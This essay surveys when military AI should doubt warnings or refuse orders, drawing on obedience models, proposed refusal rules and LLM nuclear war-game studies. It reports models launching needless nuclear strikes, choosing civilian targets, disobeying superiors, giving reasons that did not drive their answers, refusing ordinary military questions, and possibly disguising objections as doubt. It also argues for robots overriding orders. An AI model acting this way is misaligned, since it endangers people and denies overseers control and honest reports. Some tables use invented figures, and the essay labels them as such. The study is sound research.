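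The AI must check a warning against a second sensor that does not share the first one's faults, and it should work out how soon that sensor could confirm or contradict the warning. Its report to a human should give the probability that the warning is correct, the reasons for doubt, and the evidence still missing.

A machine could have all four parts without the authority to decline an order. It could forward every alarm immediately, attach its doubts and obey every instruction it received. If the leaders read that an attack was 2% likely and decided to launch anyway, the machine would not stop them.

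It is harder to let a machine doubt without also giving it authority to act on that doubt when the machine carries a weapon, because it may have to decide whether to fire before anyone can read its report. Its commander can deal with this in advance by ordering it to hold fire whenever it is less than, say, 95% sure that a target is military, so that a drone that spares a school because of its doubt is following her order.

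### The parts of refusal

A machine that refuses orders needs a different set:

- a standard for which orders are unacceptable
- a rule for whose orders count
- authority to leave a valid order undone
- a way to say that it is refusing

The standard for refusing an order could be as narrow as a ban on killing prisoners or as broad as German military law. The machine also needs a rule for who may command it and who may overrule its objections. Without that rule, it could not distinguish refusing its commander from ignoring a stranger who had stolen the codes.

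Governments will find it hardest to give a machine the authority to decline an order, because the machine could then leave the order undone even when the commander has all the information the machine has and still wants it carried out. Without that authority, the machine can object but must comply if the commander insists.

The machine also has to announce its refusal, because a silent refusal looks like a breakdown. Troops counting on covering fire need to know at once that it isn't coming. The commander needs to know the reason, so that he can check any fact the machine disputes.

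A false report can still mislead a machine with excellent standards, because none of these parts determines whether the report is true. A machine can assess warnings without a standard for unacceptable orders.

### Disobeying in the commander's interest

A machine can also disobey without having any values of its own. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot orders and a robot that decides each time whether to follow them. Both aim to get what the person wants. The person knows what that is but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot has to infer what the person wants from the orders.

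In the model, each possible action has features, such as how long a road takes and how dangerous it is. The value of an action to the person is a weighted sum:

value = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

The robot can observe the features but not their weights. It assumes that the person usually orders valuable actions but makes mistakes, so that the probability of ordering an action is proportional to exp(value/β), where β measures how error-prone the person is. The person nearly always gives the best order when β is close to zero and orders almost at random when β is very large. After observing enough orders, the robot can estimate the weights and choose the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the person ordered it.

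If the robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of what it has seen, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. It does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. All of the improvement comes from disobedience, because a robot that always obeys carries out mistaken orders too.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can help or harm the person in charge. A commander orders a self-driving supply truck to take the north road. The truck has learned from his earlier orders to assign a penalty of 1 to each hour of travel and each percentage point of ambush risk.

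| | North road | South road |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Risk of ambush | 2% | 1% |
| Cost in the truck's model | 5 | 3 |
| Extra cost of endangering a refugee camp | 0 | 4 |
| True cost if the camp is there | 5 | 7 |

The north road is slower and more dangerous, so a commander concerned only with delay and ambushes would not choose it. The truck infers that the commander made a mistake and takes the south road. This leaves him better off by 2 unless the south road runs past a refugee camp that a convoy would endanger. In that case his order was right, and the truck's disobedience leaves him worse off by 2 because its model of what he wants left out refugees.

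Suppose the truck overrides ten orders like this one. If seven were mistakes, the commander gains 7 × 2 − 3 × 2 = 8 compared with a truck that always obeys. If only three were mistakes, he loses 8.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. Robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features in the model rather than too few.

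They also propose a way for the robot to detect a bad model. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own assessment, while checking whether it could have made sense of each order on its own. If it often could not, its model is probably missing something, and it goes on obeying. By this test, a truck that keeps receiving orders it cannot explain should treat its own model as a more likely source of error than the commander.

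The restraint this model justifies is close to epistemic, because the truck doubts that the order serves the commander's purpose. A pilot might have a similar doubt on finding a school where headquarters expected a barracks. If the commander explained about the camp, the truck would have no reason to disobey.

The model does not support normative refusal, because the robot's only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences. Better inference makes the robot more effective at serving a commander's aims, including harmful ones. If a commander wants to kill prisoners, a robot that infers this correctly will help him do it, and may correct an order that would accidentally spare them.

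The robot in the model cannot ask what the person meant, although a radio call would have settled the truck's question in seconds. Later work adds conversation. Mirsky describes a five-step procedure, developed earlier with Peter Stone, for a robot that guides a blind person:

1. Keep a standing goal, such as the person's safety.
2. Work out what the person wants now.
3. Infer how they plan to get it.
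4. Check whether the plan conflicts with either goal.
5. If it does, suggest an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command.

Such a robot can object earlier than a guide dog that stops at the kerb. If the next turn is safe but the route leads to a crossing the person cannot manage, the robot can suggest another route before they get there. It can also explain why it objects. *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (2025) notes that a guide dog cannot say in detail why it stopped, and suggests adding a camera system that tells the handler the reason aloud.

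*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the relationship as a game between a leader and a follower who knows more about the hazards. If a safe path exists, the follower can steer the leader onto it by disobeying, even without final control over what the leader does. If none exists, the follower still prevents the harm, but the leader does not reach the goal. The paper cautions that on a real street the safe actions keep changing and AI systems make mistakes.

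Mirsky recommends studying guide robots before harder areas such as law enforcement, and assumes that the machine and the people it works with have the same goals. That assumption makes the guide dog a poor model for a soldier who refuses to commit a crime, because the dog and its handler both want to cross the road alive, while the soldier and the commander disagree about whether to kill prisoners. Mirsky also warns that someone could exploit a machine's ability to disobey to switch off its other safeguards, so this ability needs protection too.

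### Rules for a military robot

Grimal and Pollard (2021) propose in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that a military AI should examine orders much as a military lawyer would. The AI could receive orders itself or supervise humans who give orders to one another. They think the American standard, under which a soldier refuses only manifestly unlawful orders, would let through too many mistakes. They also reject a German-style test of human dignity, because nobody can define dignity precisely enough to program it. Their own rules combine the laws of war with the armed forces' rules of engagement.

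The AI checks who sent the order first, then the target and the likely harm to civilians, and finally the wider law and national policy. It repeats most of the checks until the attack is complete. The checks mix several kinds of restraint:

| What the AI checks | Kind of restraint if the order fails |
|---|---|
| Whether the order comes from someone entitled to give it | Doubt about authenticity |
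| Whether the target is military | Epistemic if the commander thought it was; normative if the commander knew it was not |
| Whether civilian harm would be excessive | Epistemic if the commander missed some civilians; normative if the commander knew of them and accepted too much harm |
| Whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions | Epistemic if they overlooked a safer method; normative if they rejected one |
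| Whether the order follows treaties, custom and rules of engagement | Mostly normative |
| Whether the commander is acting out of revenge or fear | Doubt about the commander's judgement, as in Hering's question |

The same failed check can therefore call for a correction or a refusal, depending on what the commander knew.

Grimal and Pollard give one example of doubting a warning and one of refusing an order. In 1988 an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner. They suggest that an AI following their rules might have picked up the airliner's identification signal in time. Doubt would have been enough to save the passengers, because the crew did not want to shoot down an airliner. In the second example, which is invented, a robot is ordered to obtain information from captured enemies "by any means necessary". It must refuse to torture them, whatever further facts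 it learns. This holds even if its own country's military manual allows torture, because treaties rank above manuals.

They distinguish three ways for the AI to refuse an order. In passive refusal, it tells the commander about the problem and lets them give a similar order again. In active refusal, it rejects the order but will consider similar ones. In preventative refusal, it also blocks similar orders from then on. Passive refusal resembles the last component of doubt, a report to a human, because the commander can hear the objection and still go ahead.

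Their most extreme scenario is a nuclear launch during a war between two nuclear powers. A president orders an attack, the order reaches a submarine commander and a general in charge of other launch sites, and then all communications fail. They would prefer an AI to examine the order before it is sent out, perhaps inside the briefcase that holds the president's launch equipment, because once two crews have the order, one may refuse while the other fires.

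The submarine's AI could refuse to launch if the target turned out to be the civilian population, and it would not have to fear for its job or its family. If another weapon would achieve a similar result, it should hold the launch at least until more information arrived. It could also refuse if it suspected that someone had tampered with the order or given it maliciously. However, it might have to accept the authorising leaders' judgement about civilian harm.

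In a summary of their article, Grimal and Pollard envisage an AI that can "override and overturn nuclear launch", but in their conclusion they recommend only passive refusal for nuclear weapons, because humans will keep control of strategic decisions and the AI should offer "a word of caution". If communications are down, the president cannot hear the AI's objection or repeat the order, so the submarine commander would have to decide how to respond.

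None of the checks tests the warning that led to the order. The scenario begins with the two countries already at war, and Grimal and Pollard leave aside the law on when a country may resort to force. Suppose a president believes a false alarm and orders a strike on a remote missile base. The order is authentic and the base is a genuine military target, so the AI might find no reason to refuse. Rules for refusing orders could therefore allow the mistake Petrov is famous for preventing, unless someone had also built a machine that could doubt the satellite warning.

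### A company's values or a country's laws

Two current approaches to refusal differ mainly in the standard they give the machine. Anthropic set out one of them in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which describes the values the company tries to train into Claude. It covers the models that Anthropic offers to the public and states that some specialised models may not fully fit it, so it doesn't settle how a military version should behave.

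Askell and colleagues make an argument much like Patel's, but without discussing Petrov. They want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people have historically needed to seize power illegitimately. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude limits how Claude may object. Like a conscientious objector, Claude can state its disagreement and decline to take part. It may not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape human control, even to resist being stopped or paused by someone with legitimate authority. The constitution also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties or to attack a power grid. These restrict Claude's own actions and don't tell it to prevent other people's,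 so Claude can always comply with them by declining to act.

Most of their reasons for this caution are reasons to doubt Claude's beliefs. Claude often sees only part of a situation and cannot check what people tell it. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. Many copies could repeat the same error, and a series of plausible steps can lead to a bad conclusion. So they prefer that Claude raise concerns or decline, ideally before a task begins. A surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through, and much the same applies to a machine giving soldiers covering fire.

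Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage saying that Claude should make it clear when it is declining but need not always explain why. This discretion would be awkward in an army, because a commander who hears only "no" cannot tell whether to correct a factual mistake or reconsider the order.

The alternative is to use the law as the standard. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law, at least in high-stakes work such as government. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would get their principals into trouble.

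*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a prisoner who was rude to a guard. Without the medicine, the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. He can sue a human warden, and the fear of being sued may deter others. If the warden is an AI, American law may leave him nobody to sue, and the AI has no career or freedom to lose. Because punishment afterwards has so little effect on a machine, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want designers to make it refuse to do such things. They add that governments should verify that AI agents will refuse before giving them any power.

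The two approaches fill in the components of refusal differently:

| Component | Anthropic's constitution | Law-following AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Broad ethical judgement and a few absolute prohibitions | The law, or its most important parts |
| Whose orders count | Anthropic, the businesses that use Claude and their customers, with different degrees of trust | The principal, within the law |
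| Authority to decline | Comes from the developer | Would come from a legal duty |
| Way to say so | Open objection, with reasons optional | Legal reasons that others can examine |

Law has a strong advantage as a standard for armies. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that democratic laws have more legitimacy than moral principles outside the law, and that courts can settle disputes about what those laws mean. A defence ministry would also more readily accept a machine that enforces its own country's law than one that enforces a company's values.

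Laws can still permit terrible things, and governments can reinterpret them in secret, as the American government did to collect phone records. Anthropic's approach gives Claude more room to deal with this problem, because Claude may consider what a legal safeguard is meant to prevent even when the law has a gap. But broad ethical judgement can also be too vague. *In Claude We Trust?* (Shany, 2026) examines how the lack of an explicit mention of human rights in Claude's constitution could matter in surveillance and armed conflict.

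Law-following AI is also less precisely defined than it sounds. O'Keefe and colleagues have not decided which laws an agent should follow, or how much risk of breaking them it may take. Workshop participants asked whether it should read laws by their wording or their purpose. They also worried about machines that enforce every rule perfectly, including rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply so strictly. An army of such machines might refuse to carry out a rescue because it would involve a minor breach of airspace rules.

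A military AI could combine the two approaches by taking its standard for which orders to refuse from the law of war and its manner of objecting from Anthropic. It would openly refuse criminal orders but would not sabotage the commander or resist being switched off. This would give it less power than a general licence to act on its own moral judgement. Only tests can show whether training can reliably produce this behaviour.

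### The cost of doubt

A machine that doubts warnings will sometimes doubt a warning of a real attack. Lowering the threshold for action reduces this risk, but only by letting the machine confirm more false alarms.

An enemy could also cause doubt deliberately. It might dazzle a satellite with a laser, jam a radar or tamper with the computers that combine their data, so that the machine receives signals unlike any in its training. If the machine treats these signals as signs of a harmless fault, the check for unfamiliar data becomes dangerous, because it would be most likely to dismiss a warning just as an attack began.

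The remedy is to treat odd sensor behaviour as evidence. Suppose the sensors behave oddly on 1% of quiet nights but on 50% of nights when an enemy attacks, because attackers usually try to blind them. Odd behaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 50, which turns starting odds of 1 to 1,000 into 1 to 20, or about a 5% chance of an attack. That is far too low to justify a nuclear launch, but high enough to wake the leaders and look for a sensor that the enemy has not interfered with.

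An AI that doubts warnings could weaken deterrence if an enemy thought that confusing the sensors would delay retaliation until it was too late. This risk matters most to a country that relies on launch on warning, because an enemy gains little by confusing the satellites of a country whose submarines could retaliate later.

The case for accepting the risk of missed warnings is therefore strongest for a country with enough weapons that would survive an attack. A missed warning would delay its response, but a false confirmation could start a war that nobody can call off. The case is weaker for a country with a small and vulnerable arsenal, and for warnings that would have told civilians to take shelter. Even those countries would be safer with a machine that reports its uncertainty than with one that does not, because their leaders could still choose to act on a low probability of attack.

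### The cost of refusal

Refusal affects deterrence more directly. In the earlier example about retaliation, the chance of an attack is 10% if the enemy expects no retaliation and 1% if the enemy is certain of it, and the attack and the retaliation each kill 50 million people. Suppose the chance of an attack falls linearly between these values as the enemy's expectation of retaliation rises, and there is also a 0.5% chance that a false alarm starts a war that kills 100 million.

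The doubting machine in this example catches 90% of false alarms but misses 1% of real attacks, and the enemy knows this. The refusing machine blocks every order to retaliate.

| Machine | Expected deaths from a deliberate attack and any retaliation | Expected deaths from a false alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never doubts or refuses | 1.00 million | 0.50 million | 1.50 million |
| Doubts warnings | 1.08 million | 0.05 million | 1.13 million |
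| Refuses to retaliate, and the enemy knows | 5.00 million | 0 | 5.00 million |
| Refuses to retaliate, and the enemy does not know | 0.50 million | 0 | 0.50 million |

Letting the machine doubt a warning saves lives here because it prevents most accidental wars and barely weakens deterrence. Letting it refuse an order saves more lives if kept secret, but leads to far more deaths if the enemy learns of it. The ability to refuse would be hard to keep secret, since engineers have to test the machine and somebody has to write down its standard. Publishing the standard, as Anthropic did with its constitution, lets citizens judge it but also reveals it to the enemy.

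The result for refusal depends heavily on how the enemy reacts. If the enemy knew that the machine would refuse, but this raised the chance of an attack only to 3%, the total would be 1.5 million, the same as for a machine that never refuses. Nobody knows how much the chance would actually rise. The survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz gave only inconsistent evidence that automating a nuclear threat makes it more convincing, so removing the possibility of refusal might gain a government less than it hopes.

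Most refusals would not weaken deterrence. A foreign enemy does not gain a reason to attack a country because its machines refuse to shoot protesters, kill prisoners or help with a coup. A government could therefore let its machines refuse such orders and leave nuclear retaliation to people, as American policy already requires.

The other drawback is that the machine could veto orders because of its own values. Voters cannot remove a machine that wrongly refuses good orders, as they can a government that gives bad ones. Thousands of copies of the same AI might also refuse at once, whereas human soldiers tend to refuse one at a time. An enemy could exploit this by painting red crosses on its ammunition trucks. If the markings fooled the machines, a rule against attacking medical vehicles would protect the ammunition.

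The argument for accepting a veto is again that a would-be dictator needs the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse to give it. O'Keefe and colleagues also make this argument. A veto limited to plainly criminal orders would preserve some of this protection and block few legitimate operations. The commander could still give the same order to human soldiers, who could also refuse it.

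## How current AI models behave when warnings are false or orders are unacceptable

Researchers have given AI models misleading warnings and the option to launch unnecessary nuclear strikes, but none of the experiments described here combines the two. The experiments therefore show how often models hold back much better than they show why.

All of them use large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT. The models read a written scenario and write an answer. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

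### A computer that is wrong about an attack

The experiment most similar to Petrov's situation was part of an undergraduate thesis, summarised in *AI-nuclear integration*. In it, 113 people and two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, the participants saw 25 early-warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea would launch, and decided whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a specialised AI.

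After each of the first four crises, the participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

| Participants | Launched without the AI's assessment | Launched with an AI that had been reliable so far |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 90% |

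Each model went through each version only ten times, so GPT-4's 40% launch rate represents four launches. Most of the human participants had no relevant expertise. Still, the models were given the same indicators in both versions and never launched when they had only the indicators, so the assessment probably changed their decision.

This mainly tests doubt. A participant who objected to any nuclear first strike would hold back with or without the AI's advice, so objections cannot explain the difference between the columns. Petrov trusted the satellite picture over the computer's verdict, while GPT-3.5 nearly always trusted the verdict over the picture. People who had seen the AI make an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis were less likely to launch, and only 9.1% of them did.

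Because the participants gave a probability as well as a decision, the author could also estimate how high that probability had to be before they acted. GPT-3.5 tended to launch when it estimated the risk at above about 54%, compared with about 61% for GPT-4 and for people. Most later experiments record only the decision, so they can't distinguish a model that gives an attack a low probability from one that has a higher threshold for launching.

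In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a different kind of error into a war game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Occasionally the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. The rival saw a real attack, so a cautious player would have doubted whether the enemy intended it rather than whether the sensors were right.

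The AI models in these war games were seldom cautious. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), almost all the games included battlefield nuclear weapons, and after a nuclear attack the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever made a concession or withdrew. One model noticed that its rival's actions did not match the rival's signals, considered deception and poor impulse control as explanations, and assumed deception. Any restraint in these games could have come from doubt, objection or fear of losing.

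*Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game with an early-warning signal for nuclear launches. A player received the signal only if it could see an enemy missile silo, which never happened in the recorded games. The loser therefore received no warning in any of the 46 matches that ended in a nuclear strike. Nobody yet knows whether a warning would have made the models fire back.

### Strikes that nobody needed

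Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a scenario in which there was nothing to doubt. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons in a dispute with a country that had none. After nine fixed rounds of escalation, the model chose a final action on a scale from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch). Launching guaranteed victory, and the other country could not retaliate.

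In the scenario's three versions, the country was losing and could win only by launching, level with the other side, or about to win anyway. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model in each of four languages, for a total of 3,240 decisions.

GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 83% of runs in every version and language, even when their side had already won. Anthropic's models launched less often. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or winning, but it launched in 90% of runs when its side was losing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched when its side was losing in 40% of English runs and in no Japanese runs.

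In those runs the enemy was the losing side, and Sonnet's own country was about to win without a strike. A model may hold back in that situation only because it finds a launch pointless. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of English runs of this version and 13% of Japanese ones. Its Japanese answers called nuclear weapons unnecessary without mentioning victims or morality.

The version in which the country is losing is a better test of objection, because a model that holds back gives up its only chance to win. Opus held back in 57% of Japanese runs, and wrote in one answer that "A nation that chooses genocide to win is not qualified for victory."

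That objection was not very stable. When Touchent told Sonnet to write its analysis in English, its launch rate in the already-won English version rose from 40% to 93%. When the instruction was to write the analysis in Japanese, the rate for the same English scenario was 37%. The facts and stakes were identical, so a commander could hardly predict when such a model would object.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used real countries and many more situations. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences about the danger, and eight models answered each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or it could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear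 force.

Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of their answers. Threats and use together made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias.

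A model's restraint in this benchmark could come from moral objection or from strategy. It is weak evidence of doubt, because the models could not ask for more information, which is often the first thing a doubtful officer would do. The answers also varied by chance between runs. All five agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

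### Refusing military requests

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured how often 31 public models and three military ones refused to answer questions a soldier might ask. US Army veterans wrote the 221 questions, choosing realistic ones that a model might treat as unsafe. Refusal rates among the public models ranged from 26% to 98%. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and treats these refusals as a defect.

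They counted answers that cited missing knowledge separately from refusals on grounds of safety or policy, which comes close to separating doubt from objection. In a second set of 1,047 computer-written questions, many had no possible answer. One was about the weaknesses of "the carrier" but didn't name a ship. Llama 4 Scout cited missing knowledge in 12% of its answers to this set and refused on policy grounds in 43%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 99% on policy grounds and never cited missing knowledge. The topic may have triggered its refusals before it detected that the question made no sense. But not knowing an answer is different from doubting a report, and none of these questions was an order to fire.

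*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found almost no refusals when it tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7% of them. Johns and colleagues had screened the questions for violent content, whereas the veterans had looked for questions that models would reject, so refusal rates depend heavily on how the questions are chosen. The questions also mostly tested knowledge of the rules, so the results don't show whether a model would follow them.

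The clearest evidence of objection comes from *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado asked eight models for help with 322 plain violations of the law of war, such as disguising soldiers as civilians. The models refused between 89% and 100% of the requests. Doubt about the facts could not explain these refusals, although a stranger's question is easier to refuse than a commander's order. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) welcomes the results but warns that the refusals may not last through long conversations or when a model acts with little supervision.

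GPT-4o answered about 95% of the questions on military rules correctly and refused 99% of the requests to break the law of war. But when Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o and two other models, all three chose some civilian targets. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had carried out attacks that it often called harmful when asked separately, so a model that correctly judges an action to be wrong may still carry it out.

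GPT-5.2's results are even harder to reconcile. It refused 95% of the veterans' questions and recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers to Jensen and colleagues, but it launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's game, so its refusals did not predict how it would play. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game, partly because several models would not answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 may have treated the launch as a harmless move.

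### Helping people to disobey

How a model responds to people who want to disobey bad orders might also show its attitude to such orders. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests for help in breaking a rule. In most, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from someone with no right to impose it, was unfairly applied, or deserved an exception, for instance for a conscientious objector. A smaller control group involved good rules. Military command was the authority in 47 cases.

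Across 18 configurations, AI models declined 75% of requests to break bad rules. They helped with the other 25%, compared with 4% of requests to break good rules, so they did distinguish between the two. Danger explains only part of the reluctance, since the models still declined 60% of the requests that needed no dangerous knowledge.

More than half of the refusals discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. The true share may be lower, because the grading model found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. But some models evidently identified a rule as bad and still refused to help anyone break it.

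These refusals also have mixed causes. A model may refuse because it has only the user's word that a rule is unjust, because of the possible consequences, or simply because it defers to the authority. Grok-4 helped with 58% of requests to break bad rules but also with 34% of requests to break good ones, so its greater willingness to help was not a sign of better judgement.

A high refusal rate here is no reason to expect a model to refuse a criminal order, and may even be a reason to expect it to comply. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* compares these results with a test by Andy Hall in which models tended to act on authoritarian directives. Disobedience doesn't guarantee restraint either. *Nuclear Deployed!* (2025) describes 14,400 simulations with 12 models, in which AI agents took catastrophic actions without being induced to and could also violate their superiors' commands.

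### Four versions of the same decision

The thesis experiment varies the warning but not the proposed act, while Touchent varies how much the strike is needed but keeps the facts certain. Neither separates doubt about the warning from objection to the order, a distinction already familiar to researchers who study refusals. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) notes that earlier work treats "epistemic abstention", declining for lack of knowledge, as a separate category. Finding out which kind of restraint a model has would require varying both the warning and the order in the same experiment.

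Such a test might put an AI in control of a missile battery and warn it that an enemy launcher in the desert has fired at its base. In the reliable version, a satellite and a radar both report the missile. In the unreliable version, only the satellite does, the satellite is known to mistake sunlight for launches, and the radar should have detected a missile by now but has not. In both versions, the commander then gives an authentic order to destroy either the launcher, which is acceptable, or a hospital in the nearest enemy town, which is not.

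The table gives invented rates at which different models would withhold fire.

| Model | Reliable warning, launcher | Unreliable warning, launcher | Reliable warning, hospital | Unreliable warning, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only doubts | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Only objects | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Refuses anything military | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The last column is nearly useless on its own because all three models hold back there at about the same rate, so a researcher who tested only that case might praise them all for the same virtue. The middle columns show how they differ. The model that only doubts would bomb the hospital once both sensors agreed, and the model that only objects would fire at the launcher because of sunlight. The first column identifies the model that refuses everything, which would be no use to an army and would show no judgement about facts or morality.

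This puts the counterfactual test into practice. A researcher can give a model the same scenario hundreds of times and change one fact, whereas nobody could rerun Petrov's night with a genuine attack.

Because the models are so inconsistent, the researcher would need many runs per case. With 30 runs, as in Touchent's experiment, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for 400 runs. The researcher would also need many different scenarios, in case a model has learned something peculiar about hospitals. The wording should stay as similar as possible, because Johns and colleagues found that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger refusals by themselves.

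### Why a model's explanation is not enough

Models often give reasons that did not determine their answers, so asking a model why it held back is not a reliable way to find out. In the thesis experiment, GPT-3.5 launched nine times after the misleading assessment. In five of those cases, its explanation omitted the assessment and described the indicators themselves as dangerous, although the model had never launched on those indicators alone.

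Experiments outside the military have found the same problem. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), showed models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then leaned towards "A" on new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged the hint only about a quarter of the time.

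An instruction can also change how often a model explains its decision without changing the decision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request from Mavi and colleagues but explained its refusal in only 25% of cases. When they added an instruction referring to humanitarian law and human rights, that rose to 98%. The legal reasons may have been good, but the model had already been refusing without stating them.

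Touchent found a stronger link between words and actions. In the English runs where Sonnet's side was already winning, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 cases where its reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. But Touchent drew up the list of moral words after reading the answers, and the model produced its reasons and its decision together, so the moral language may not have caused the restraint.

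### When an objection looks like a doubt

People also misreport their reasons, often without lying. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can find a justification that seems reasonable. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) with a fake medical test, a strip of paper that never changed colour. Students who believed an unchanged strip meant bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test than students who believed it meant good news.

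In the same way, an officer who dreads retaliation might sincerely say he doubts a missile warning that he would have trusted if it had led only to an evacuation.

If an organisation accepts "the sensor may be wrong" as a reason to stop but punishes "this would be wrong", anyone with a moral objection has a motive to describe it as a doubt. American military law comes close to this, since it rules out conscience as an excuse for disobeying a lawful order. Something similar could happen to an AI in training. If its trainers penalise moral refusals but accept expressions of uncertainty, training will favour uncertainty in the cases where the model would otherwise have refused, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

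The damage to the warning system could be serious. Suppose, in another invented example, that an AI reports doubt about 90% of false alarms and 5% of real attacks. If a warning is equally likely to be false or real, there is a 95% chance that an alarm the AI doubts is false. Now suppose the AI also objects to retaliation, and expresses this by reporting doubt about 40% of the warnings it would otherwise have confirmed. It then reports doubt about 94% of false alarms and 43% of real attacks, and the chance that an alarm it reports doubting is false falls to 69%.

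Leaders who did not know about the hidden objection would think the chance of a real attack was 5% when it was 31%. If they did know, they would trust every doubt less, including the sincere ones. An officer or machine in Petrov's position, with good evidence that the computer was wrong, would then find it harder to persuade anyone.

Rules that let a machine object openly would remove much of its motive to present an objection as doubt about the warning. Some motive would remain if commanders routinely overrode objections but listened to doubts. Researchers could test for this by asking the model in the four-part test how likely the warning is to be real. Its answer should depend on the satellite and the radar. If the probability drops when the target changes from the launcher to the hospital, the model's objection has affected its report of the facts.
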